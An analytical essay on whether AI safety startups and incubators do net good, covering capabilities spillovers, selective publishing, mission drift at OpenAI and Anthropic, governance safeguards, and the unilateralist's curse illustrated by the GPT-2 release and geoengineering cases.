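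Besides relying on cost, Hobbhahn wanted funders to choose research plans that weren't too closely tied to capabilities and leaders with a record of caring about safety. Mechanize shows why a record in a related field may not be enough, since Besiroglu had spent years at a respected research group whose work safety researchers used.

### Is the effect too small to matter?

Like Kidd and Christiano, AE Studio thought so many people were already working on capabilities that any progress from safety startups would be "functionally negligible."

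AE Studio also cited its survey of more than 100 alignment researchers who worked on grants. About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."

The result shows that most of these researchers reject a very strict rule. Almost any useful research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so the rule would forbid much of their own work. Someone could reject the rule and still oppose a project with a 50% chance of making models much stronger. The survey had no question about how large the side effects were, so it can't support the claim that they are negligible.

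As a rough estimate, suppose a startup adds 0.01% to a year's AI progress. AI would then reach the same point about 53 minutes sooner. If a hundred startups each did this every year for five years, AI progress would be about 18 days ahead of where it would otherwise be.

To compare this with the benefits, suppose that an extra year of preparation would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing 53 minutes would then increase the chance by about one in a million. A startup that reduced it by one in 100,000 through its safety work would do ten times as much good as harm. None of these figures are measurements, but if a safety startup's side effects were really this small, it would need to achieve very little to outweigh them.

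If a startup instead invented a training method that every developer copied, and it made progress 5% faster for a year, AI would arrive about two and a half weeks sooner and the chance of a catastrophe would rise by about one in 2,000. This is 500 times as much harm as in the first example. Even if only one startup in 500 invented such a method and the rest each brought AI forward by 53 minutes, that one startup would cause about half of the total speedup. So AE Studio could be wrong about the combined effect of safety startups even if it is right about almost every one of them.

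Tools that automate AI research could also speed up AI capabilities more than calculated, because faster research can produce better tools, which speed up research further.

The effect shrinks if developers would have done the work anyway. If they would have discovered the 5% method themselves six months later, the startup brings AI forward by only about nine days. If a supplier adds 0.01% to a year's progress but its customers would otherwise have done nine-tenths of the work, the speedup falls from 53 minutes to about five. These estimates are easy to bias, because a founder who wants to start a company can always say that someone else was about to do the same work.

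### What would make a startup net positive?

In the discussion of *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, Oliver Habryka said that almost all startups are good for the world, and that the few harmful ones usually try to build extremely powerful AI or speed up research done by AI. Habryka thinks people in the safety community are unusually likely to start such companies because they expected both technologies before most investors did, which gives them an advantage in making money from them.

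Habryka distinguished between a startup that does more good than harm and one that substantially improves safety. Doing more good than harm is relatively easy, since a company only has to avoid causing harm on average and help in some way. He thinks the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno are probably good for the world, though he allowed that they might attract enough investment to AI to make them net negative. Neither company set out to make AI safer. A safety funder should ask for more than a net benefit, because ordinary investors will already fund a good music generator.

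When Habryka assessed Elicit, an AI tool for researchers, he asked whether it would bring powerful AI sooner, make the eventual jump in abilities more sudden, or use up political goodwill needed for coordination. He doubted that Elicit was doing much of any of these, but still didn't think it was obvious whether its overall effect was good or bad.

Another participant sorted companies mainly by what they work on:

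- Companies that work on interpretability, alignment, evaluations or security are net positive. Goodfire and Gray Swan are examples.
- Companies that apply AI to a particular job without making it generally more capable are debatable. So are companies like Anthropic, which keep up with the most advanced models while investing heavily in safety.
- Companies that try to build AI with general human-level abilities without a serious commitment to safety are net negative, as are those that speed up the race with no benefit to make up for it.

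A company's field doesn't determine how others will use its products. An evaluation company could sell tests only for finding dangerous behavior, or it could sell almost the same tests as training material. Even interpretability, which one commenter considered an obvious choice, drew a warning that a startup should prove it has improved people's understanding of models, not just their sense of understanding.

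A more skeptical commenter first claimed that every for-profit company founded by safety-conscious people had been net negative, but soon limited this to companies building general-purpose frontier models. The commenter added that narrow AI companies were probably good if they had almost no chance of speeding up more general AI. The remaining disagreement was largely about frontier companies, which few founder programs set out to create.

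Asking who would buy a safety startup's product, and why, helps in judging its potential harm as well as its profit. If hospitals buy a tool because it catches dangerous mistakes, its sales depend on safety. If AI developers buy it because their models score higher after training on it, the startup will earn more by improving capabilities, whatever its founders intended.

One participant suggested that a startup could sell another party the right to buy it for a billion dollars, so that its founders would have no financial reason to make it worth more. But the holder of that right would still profit from further growth, and a startup can speed up AI a great deal before it is worth a billion dollars.

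### Publishing some results and withholding others

To limit capabilities externalities, Hobbhahn proposed differential publishing, which means releasing work that helps safety and withholding work that mainly helps capabilities. He wanted organizations to estimate how much each result would contribute to safety and to capabilities, and to consult trusted outsiders before deciding whether to publish. He also recommended responsible disclosure, in which researchers first tell the people who can fix a problem.

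The startup that tests whether models can break into networks could publish the success rate and the kinds of attack that worked, but give its full agent only to the model's developer and government testers. An interpretability group might publish a way to detect when a model is lying but withhold a trick it found for making training cheaper.

If a startup withholds its methods, other researchers can't properly check its results and may waste months rediscovering what it withheld. A company also has commercial reasons for secrecy and could describe an ordinary trade secret as a danger to the world. Outside reviewers can help, as long as they don't work for a competitor or own shares in the startup.

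It can also be hard to predict which results will matter. In 2017, a careful reviewer might have approved publishing reinforcement learning from human feedback because it was a promising way to make AI do what people want. The reviewer would have been right about that, but might not have foreseen how much the technique would help developers sell chatbots.

Differential publishing works best for research groups, which can choose what to release. It does much less to limit the harm from a company like Mechanize, because its customers are the developers who could use its work to improve their models. Such a startup has to decide what to sell and to whom, usually before it knows whether it can survive without those sales.

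## Do safety organizations drift from their mission?

Decisions about what to sell can gradually move an organization away from its founders' original purpose, which is called mission drift. People who worry about it usually point to OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters of AI safety helped fund both companies, which now compete to build the most powerful AI. Safeguards against drift don't help if founders planned to build powerful AI all along, so the staff of a founder program have to notice such plans before helping them start.

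### How drift happens

Customers have little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, so a startup that depends on them can drift from its mission without anyone deciding to give up on safety. For example, a startup might sell law firms software that detects when an AI agent deceives them. The agents rarely deceive anyone, so the firms hardly notice this feature, but they love the software's log of everything an agent does because it helps them bill clients. The startup hires engineers to improve the log, and two years later almost everyone there works on billing.

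Investors can add to the pressure. In *Risk Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley propose that venture capitalists, who depend on rare huge successes, use their influence to persuade cautious founders to take big risks. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) cite a related worry that investors who fund a company in stages can use the next payment to make it give safety a lower priority.

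Commenting on AE Studio's essay about alignment startups, Zac Hatfield-Dodds warned that many founders naively adopt the risk appetite of funders who hold a portfolio. A careful plan might have a 60% chance of producing a company worth $20 million, while a bold plan has a 5% chance of producing one worth $1 billion. The bold plan is worth about four times as much on average, and an investor with 40 companies following such plans can expect two to succeed. But a founder who follows it has only one company and a 95% chance of losing it, along with its safety work. AE Studio suggested a trust through which safety startups would share in one another's success. This would protect the founders' finances, but not the work of the companies that failed.

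New employees may also care less about the mission than the founders did, especially if the company pays them partly in shares. OpenAI had about 100 employees in 2019 and 770 when its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Even if everyone from 2019 had stayed, they would have been only 13% of the staff. Nearly all 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft, which forced the board to take Altman back (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). They may have been loyal to Altman or thought the board was wrong, so their threat doesn't prove that they put money first.

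Founders can also come to believe that the mission depends on the company's survival. If careful people have to be among the leaders to influence how AI develops, anything that keeps their company among the leaders seems to serve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees this reasoning in Anthropic's filing for its stock offering. In his summary, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The same argument could excuse almost any compromise, even if Anthropic is right about its rivals.

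A change of purpose isn't always bad. Two organizers of BlueDot's Incubator Week argue that losing customers can force a startup to drop a poor idea, while researchers on grants can spend years on the wrong problem. Nonprofits can also drift toward work that pleases grantmakers or gets into prestigious conferences.

### Did the leading AI companies begin as safety organizations?

A commenter on Catalyze Impact's first announcement wrote that all the leading AI companies seemed to have come from attempts to found safety organizations, and asked how Catalyze would avoid repeating this. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had explicitly planned to build larger and larger models, and that DeepMind didn't look like an attempt to start a safety organization. This commenter agreed that safety had motivated people at all three companies, but said those people had known they would be building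 the most advanced AI.

DeepMind is the weakest example of a safety organization drifting from its mission. Its founders started it in 2010 to build general AI, and Google bought it four years later. Google DeepMind's stated mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity," which almost any AI developer could adopt.

OpenAI is a closer fit. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that aimed for AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Its donors had committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this over the next few years. The founders warned that advanced AI could do enormous damage if built or used incorrectly, but they wanted to create a leading research institution rather than a group that only studied risks.

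The safety funder Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, though it knew that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI research. It expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

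The two organizations also had close personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that OpenAI mainly gained the public backing of a safety funder.

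OpenAI would probably exist even without the grant. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, someone who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started without the grant at "effectively 0%." More likely, it would have had to raise money again a little sooner.

Another participant thought the money could still have mattered, because a lab that can afford more experiments is more likely to have a breakthrough. In the participant's example, each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of success. An extra $30 million would then raise the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73% for a lab that already had $100 million, but would make almost no difference to a lab with $1 billion. OpenAI's donors had promised $1 billion, but OpenAI could only run experiments with money it had received.

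OpenAI (2019) said that it had decided to grow much faster than planned and would need billions of dollars. To raise the money, it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI still intended to focus on new technology instead of commercial products. In 2025 it replaced this structure with an ordinary for-profit one that has a legal duty to consider the public benefit, and AP (2026) reported that it had filed preliminary paperwork for a stock offering.

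Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company," but it was always open about its interest in powerful models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said he wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. His team had worked on OpenAI's GPT-3. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, took part.

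In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. This was more than 900 times what Anthropic had raised in 2021.

The claim put to Catalyze is wrong about DeepMind and only partly right about the other two. OpenAI gave up the freedom from financial pressure that its founders had valued, but it had wanted to lead AI research from the beginning. Anthropic has grown enormously while doing roughly what it said it would. Its history is a warning about founders who sincerely believe that building powerful AI is the best way to make it safe. A charter binding them to their original plan wouldn't have stopped them.

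### Has their safety work outweighed the acceleration?

Some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world because it advanced AI and created excitement about it. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately choose profit when it conflicts with their missions. Critics of Anthropic's early investors think AI safety supporters should have coordinated to keep another developer of general AI from getting started.

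Tallinn replies that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and that he spends his profits from AI investments on safety. He also admits he is often unsure whether an investment does good or harm overall. Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favor.

A safety-minded investor can have influence even if someone else would have supplied the money. Open Philanthropy hoped that working with OpenAI would give safety research more legitimacy and safety researchers better career options. Karnofsky reportedly used his board seat to encourage OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, though it's hard to know what they would have done otherwise. Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But Fried and Reiter expect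 that if a company like Anthropic gives up a profitable opportunity for safety, its rivals will take it.

Anthropic's success has also created a lot of money for good causes. The company's seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each and have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the offering price, those pledges are worth about $112 billion. Anthropic has also put shares worth about $70 billion into a public benefit fund. The money doesn't have to go to AI safety, and it may arrive too late to do much good if AI becomes dangerous soon.

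None of this shows whether the companies have been net positive. If an extra year of preparation reduces the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, as in the earlier example, a company that brought powerful AI forward by a year would have to reduce the chance by one point in other ways to offset the lost year. It is much easier to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic have done this for someone who thinks Google or another company would have moved almost as quickly than for someone who thinks they started the race.

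### How common is drift?

In a discussion about for-profit safety companies, one skeptic said such companies "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse." A BlueDot organizer had often heard this claim but didn't know of enough examples to call it an established pattern. The organizer considered Anthropic the strongest example and said even its overall effect was complicated. Neither side named a smaller safety company that had abandoned its purpose.

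A few famous companies can't show how often safety companies drift from their mission, because drifting may be part of what made them famous. Companies that quietly sell safety tests or go bankrupt get much less attention. Suppose that out of 100 safety companies, ten drift into building and selling powerful AI. If three of those ten become famous but only one of the other 90 does, three of the four famous companies will have drifted, although the true rate is 10%.

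Someone could get a better estimate by listing every for-profit safety company started in a given period and recording what its founders said it was for. Five years later, they could check what each company sold, what its staff worked on and whether it had closed. They would have to include the companies that closed, since a company that fails while sticking to its purpose hasn't drifted.

Until someone does this, the skeptic and the organizer are both mostly relying on judgement. The famous cases show that drift can have enormous consequences, so a founder program has reason to take precautions even if it thinks drift is rare.

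### Do legal and ownership safeguards work?

When asked about its plans, Catalyze promised to select participants who cared about impact, and to help founders write a charter, choose a legal structure and vet investors and board members. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried most of these safeguards.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with no owners expecting a profit, but it still needed billions of dollars. Its nonprofit status did make the original mission harder to discard, because OpenAI had to negotiate its 2025 restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee its charitable obligations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions to protect charitable assets and prioritize safety. Nonprofit status should protect the mission better in a small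 research group that never needs to buy much computing power.

OpenAI's for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. This protects directors who want to give up some profit for safety, but it doesn't force them to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than this legal freedom because it expected to face difficult decisions over powerful AI.

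Charter clauses can be stricter, but someone has to enforce them, and an outside official is more reliable than a company's good intentions. In 2019, OpenAI made investors and employees sign agreements that its charter came before their financial interests. But it reserved the right to change how the structure worked, and six years later it gave up the capped-profit model. During that restructuring, it also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doesn't think the deletion matters much, because the attorneys general still require the nonprofit to focus on safety.

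Mission-minded directors can also control a company's board. They controlled OpenAI's in 2023, but they lost their fight to remove Altman, and most of those who had opposed him left. Fried and Reiter compare this to Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever. In 2021 the directors announced that the company would stop sales through its Israeli licensee. Unilever then gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. In both cases, the directors hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

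The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, still appoints every director of the for-profit company. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep this power even if it sold its 26% stake. But according to the critics' site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who are supposed to restrain the company also run it. One of the other two directors is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

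Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove most of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors chosen by the trust became a majority only in April 2026. Before the stock offering, a large majority of investors could dismiss the trust. Fried and Reiter think this power made the trust's members less likely to do something disastrous, but also less able to protect the mission.

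The public's shares now carry at most 49.9% of the general vote, and a single share held by Anthropic's co-founders carries the rest. This protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but it makes the mission depend heavily on the founders. Mowshowitz says the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. He also sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Anthropic would need customers under any voting arrangement, since it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

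Choosing investors carefully helps mainly at the beginning. Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders wanted to limit how much venture capitalists' desire for profit shaped their early strategy. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round, and FTX collapsed later that year. Its shares had no votes, which limited the damage. In the third round, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board. By 2026, Anthropic needed far more money than a few sympathetic donors could supply.

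### Could an incubator keep the right to buy the company?

A commenter suggested that Catalyze itself hold an option, like the one described earlier, to buy each organization for $1 billion. If a company became worth $5 billion, Catalyze could buy it for $1 billion, and the founders and investors would lose the other $4 billion. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns worked similarly. A $10 million investment in its first capped round could have returned at most $1 billion, and anything above that would have gone to the nonprofit.

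Catalyze has its own reason to want growth, and it would have to find $1 billion to use the option, perhaps by borrowing against the company or bringing in a partner who might care only about profit. To avoid this, the option could go to a charity with a duty to reduce risk, and the agreement could forbid it from reselling the company to the highest bidder.

Venture investors would probably dislike the option, because they depend on rare companies that become worth many billions. That might be useful, since a founder who agrees to the limit shows some willingness to give up a fortune, and a company that can't attract venture money is less likely to start building frontier models. But the founders most likely to drift could join a program without a limit. OpenAI's experience also suggests that investors and founders will try to renegotiate a limit once it gets in the way of raising money.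 Catalyze would have to refuse them just when its most successful company said it couldn't survive otherwise.

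## Does having more independent founders make harmful projects more likely?

Founders who remain committed to their mission can still misjudge which projects will serve it. Carrying out a bad idea usually requires other people's help, and some of them will see the problem and refuse. But if a project needs nobody else's consent, one person's mistake is enough for it to go ahead, and the chance that someone makes that mistake grows with the number of people who could. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A founder program increases the number of people who might act alone, but only some of the organizations it produces could impose the consequences of a mistake on everyone else.

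### How the curse works

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem and described it with a simple model. *N* people share the same goals, and each could start a certain project. The project's true value is *V*, which is negative if the project would do harm. Nobody knows *V*, so each person makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and starts the project if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative.

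Someone facing a harmful project makes the right decision as long as their error is less than −*V*. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is less than *x*, each person gets it right with probability *F*(−*V*). All *N* of them have to get it right for the project not to happen, so:

chance that someone wrongly starts it = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person would start the project 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person starts it is 50% with four people, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty.

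Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, and the average estimate is correct. But what happens depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of twenty estimates is usually much too high. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have brought in rabbits but hadn't. Austin's rabbits spread across the country and destroyed large areas of farmland.

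Real founders may do worse than the model predicts. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, which applies the idea to groups that campaign for the interests of AI systems, points out that people tend to favor their own ideas. If this raised all ten estimates by half a unit, the 82% chance would rise to about 97.5%. The people with the worst judgement would also start the most bad projects and would probably run them badly.

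### Does it help if founders need a funder?

Bostrom and colleagues didn't model funders, but most founders can't get far without money. Suppose that ten founders could each start the project, but a funder has to approve it first. The funder is as error-prone as each founder, but its errors are independent of theirs. The table compares a harmful project (*V* = −1) with a beneficial one (*V* = +1).

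| Who must approve | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 82% | almost never |
| The only funder | 13% | 16% |
| Any one of three funders | 33% | 0.4% |
| At least two of three funders | 6% | 7% |
| All three funders | 0.3% | 40% |

A single funder is a strong check on harmful projects, even though its judgement is no better than anyone else's. However many founders apply, the chance of a harmful project can't rise above the funder's error rate of 16%. A founder who can apply to three funders is much more likely to get money for a bad idea, but a good idea is also much less likely to go unfunded because one funder misjudged it.

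If the three funders voted, they would make fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single funder. But they would have to share their assessments and accept being outvoted, and a founder rejected by one funder can usually apply to the next. The new fortunes from AI could make it easier to find another funder. With ten independent funders, any of whom can approve the harmful project, it goes ahead 68% of the time, so most of the benefit of having funders screen projects is lost.

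A project that needs two founders is also somewhat safer than one that needs only one. The chance that at least two of the ten misjudge the harmful project is 49%. But a program that matches co-founders could introduce those two if they don't know each other.

The illustration assumes funders look at the project's possible harms. A funder who only asks whether the founders can carry out their plan would approve a harmful project as readily as a good one. Some harmful actions require almost no funding, such as posting a dangerous tool online or sending a careless letter to a minister.

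### When does founding an organization fit the model?

The curse is most worrying when one group can act without the others, the harm falls on everyone, and nobody can easily undo it. A campaign that turns AI safety into a partisan issue could meet all three conditions. If one group's campaign leads a political party to adopt the cause and its opponents to reject it, the other groups can't ensure that the public still sees them as nonpartisan.

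Most research groups don't fit the model nearly as well. If ten groups are already studying the inner workings of AI systems and an eleventh starts with a poor method, the others can ignore it or publish a criticism. The eleventh group may waste money and people's time, but it hasn't forced its mistake on anyone. The model can still apply to a research group, for example if the group discovers something dangerous and has to decide whether to publish.

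Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that although the curse gives entrepreneurs good reason to expect failure, it is a poor reason for society to discourage them. He compares this to drug research, where a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for further testing despite signs of side effects, because later tests exist to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most when a disaster is unlikely but extreme, when regulation is weak, or when a technology is new, and he expects all three to be true of future AI.

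Armstrong also argues that small companies have less need to worry than giants such as Google, because governments can more easily regulate a small company's product after it causes trouble. That is reassuring about a startup that sells safety software to hospitals, but regulation can't undo the publication of a secret.

The model also assumes that people make mistakes independently. AI safety founders often read the same essays, attend the same programs and ask the same people for advice, so they are likely to be wrong about the same things. If half of the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the chance that at least one of ten founders started the harmful project would fall from 82% to 54%. But shared errors also make a colleague's second opinion less useful, because the colleague is probably making the same mistake.

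Founders can also learn from what others avoid. *Digital minds advocacy* recommends asking whether others have already had the idea and, if so, why none of them acted on it. If twenty experienced people considered a publicity stunt and rejected it, the twenty-first should doubt their own enthusiasm. But if nobody had the time or money, their inaction is little evidence about whether the idea was good. People who want more AI safety organizations think a lack of time or money is very often the reason.

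### Lobbying and publicity campaigns

*Digital minds advocacy* describes ten advocacy groups that share the same goals and are each right 90% of the time. Each must decide whether to turn the treatment of AI systems into a major political issue now or wait until the science is better. If waiting is the right choice, there is still a 65% chance that at least one group will go ahead. The first group to act is also likely to act too early, since it has the least patience or the most confidence.

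The best-documented case of a founder setting off this kind of reaction comes from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. According to The Japan Times (2023), Luke Iseman, founder of the startup Make Sunsets, released two weather balloons containing sulfur dioxide in Mexico. He hoped they would reach the stratosphere, where the gas reflects sunlight, but he never found out what happened to them.

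Mexico said the launch had violated its sovereignty and announced plans to ban solar geoengineering. Make Sunsets, a two-person startup, canceled its next launches there, and Iseman told TIME that he wanted to work with governments. The Jakarta Post's *Mexico to ban controversial solar geoengineering* (2023) notes that the backlash came as more and more scientists and policymakers were calling for further study of the technology. A media analysis described by SRM360 found a common view that the startup, which sold "cooling credits," had undermined trust in research experiments.

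Two balloons can't have had any noticeable effect on the climate, so nearly all the harm was to other people's chances of doing careful research. Whether that was a harm depends on your view of geoengineering. One policy expert thought Mexico could now bring other countries together to agree on either a ban or proper rules. Iseman was also running a business, whereas Bostrom and colleagues' model assumes that everyone wants only the common good.

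A case from American AI politics is more ambiguous. In 2026, two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, presented a draft law that would have strengthened federal oversight of advanced AI but overridden many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that these ads will discourage other politicians from proposing compromises on AI safety. He doubts that the bill would have passed anyway, and considers the group's strategy reasonable in itself, though it has downsides. Other campaigns may turn out much better, and supporters of direct advocacy cite ControlAI's campaign among British politicians.

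Leicht argues for more independent groups because, when a few similar organizations represent AI safety, opponents can easily attack the whole cause by attacking them. He wants groups that can speak to national security hawks, left-wing populists and supporters of the tech industry in terms familiar to each, and he accepts that these groups will sometimes fight one another.

This looks like the opposite of the curse, but both could be right. If voters and politicians see the groups as separate, one group's blunder mostly hurts that group, and having many groups spreads the risk. But if they think of them all as "the AI safety people," each new group adds another chance of a blunder that hurts them all. Leicht's plan therefore depends on the new groups being visibly different from the old ones, which they might not be if their founders all come from the same program and have the same donors.

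### Demonstrations of dangerous abilities

A public demonstration can persuade people that a danger is real, but it can also teach them how to cause it. A startup might show on television that an AI agent can shut down a water plant. This might lead officials who had ignored written warnings to act, but it might also lead a criminal who hadn't known the attack was possible to try it. Other groups may have built the same demonstration and decided to show it only to the government.

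In a close parallel from biology, scientists built the horsepox virus, an extinct relative of smallpox, and published their work. They hoped it would lead to a better smallpox vaccine, but critics feared it would help someone make smallpox. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred does what the others have rightly left alone.

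Biosecurity experts disagreed about how much damage the publication did. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that building such a virus would remain technically difficult even with the published work, which limits who could misuse it. If they are right, the scientists may have made a good decision or only a slightly bad one. They were not necessarily wrong to go ahead just because other teams held back.

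### Releasing an information hazard

Information hazards are true information whose spread can cause harm. They fit the model almost perfectly, because one person can release a secret that everyone else has kept, and nobody can make it secret again. In the 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of important decisions.

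The best-known AI case involves GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it released only a weaker version at first. Several other organizations followed its lead. Shevlane reports in *Artefacts of Intelligence* that Hugging Face promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did, and that the Israeli company AI21 held back its own model even though it thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger.

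Their restraint didn't keep the technology private. In August 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released *OpenGPT-2*, a copy of the full model. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling did much of the work. They argued that plenty of other people could make a copy too, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. Researchers at the software company Salesforce also released a large model, after consulting an outside nonprofit but not OpenAI's policy team.

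Google was in effect the students' funder because it had given them free computing power. It had a commercial reason to support them, since it wanted researchers to publish work that ran on its chips, and it did little to check for harm. One of the students told Shevlane that Google's staff asked them only to release the model quietly.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November, and one of its employees told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. The feared wave of disinformation hadn't appeared by then. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had copied the full model, and that it had found no malicious use of the versions already available. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by 2024 anyone could train a model of this kind for about $20.

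GPT-2 therefore illustrates how easily one group can overrule the caution of many, but it doesn't illustrate the potential harm well, because the students' judgement about this model looks better in hindsight than OpenAI's. The same thing could happen with a model that really was dangerous, and the groups that held back would have no more power to stop it.

### What can founders do about the curse?

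Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to follow it.

The simplest precaution is to share evidence and reasons with the other people who could act before anyone decides. Connor Leahy, then a student, did this in 2019 when he thought he had copied the full GPT-2. He announced that he would release his copy on July 1, wrote about 11,000 words explaining why, and asked people to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* describes how he read every reply and spent an hour talking with OpenAI's staff, who didn't persuade him. A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, then convinced him that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2, because someone would eventually build a truly dangerous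 model, and by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns.

Leahy's copy was weaker than even the version that OpenAI had already released, so he gave up very little by withholding it. In *Addendum*, he wrote that releasing it could still have had some effect and would have undermined his message. One reader suspected that he had changed his mind partly because important people had treated him with respect. If so, treating founders with respect may help persuade them to drop a harmful plan.

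Talking works less well when the founder doesn't know who else could act, or when explaining the plan would reveal dangerous information. People may also still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

A founder can instead correct their own estimate. Their decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, so they should ask how good the project is likely to be if everyone else has judged it bad. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best cutoff for going ahead when projects' true values follow a bell curve around zero and errors in estimating them are typically as large as the values themselves. One person deciding alone should act if their estimate is above zero, but the cutoff rises to 0.54 for each of two people and to 1 for each of four.

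With four people and a cutoff of 1, the chance that someone starts the harmful project in the earlier example falls from 50% to 9%. A project as beneficial as that one is harmful would still go ahead 94% of the time. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that when identical people all follow the best shared rule of this kind, none can improve the outcome by switching to a different rule alone. Such rules are hard to apply because founders don't receive estimates in clear numerical units and usually have to guess how many other people could act.

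The third approach is to keep your own opinion but let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought." AI21 did this when it followed OpenAI's release schedule. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If everyone agreed that only the tallest person could start the project, the chance of a mistake would be 16% however many people there were. With a majority vote, ten people would wrongly approve the harmful project only about 0.2% of the time. When a vote is impossible, founders can imagine how one would turn out and follow the result.

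Scientists have managed something like this. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its dangers together. The pause held until the next year, when they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California.

It is harder to decide who should vote on an AI safety campaign. If only the people able to run one can vote, the vote will favor running it, because people who think campaigns are harmful don't start campaign groups. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, which for AI could include almost everyone alive.

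The remedies also work only if nearly everyone follows them. If nine careful founders hold back but a tenth has never heard of the curse, the tenth alone will decide whether the project goes ahead.

### Don't sensible people already correct for this?

The 82% applies only to people who act on their first impressions. Perfectly rational people wouldn't start a project just because their own estimate was positive. They would also consider what the others' inaction suggested about the project, and would hold back more often as a result. A large group of well-meaning people therefore won't inevitably cause harm.

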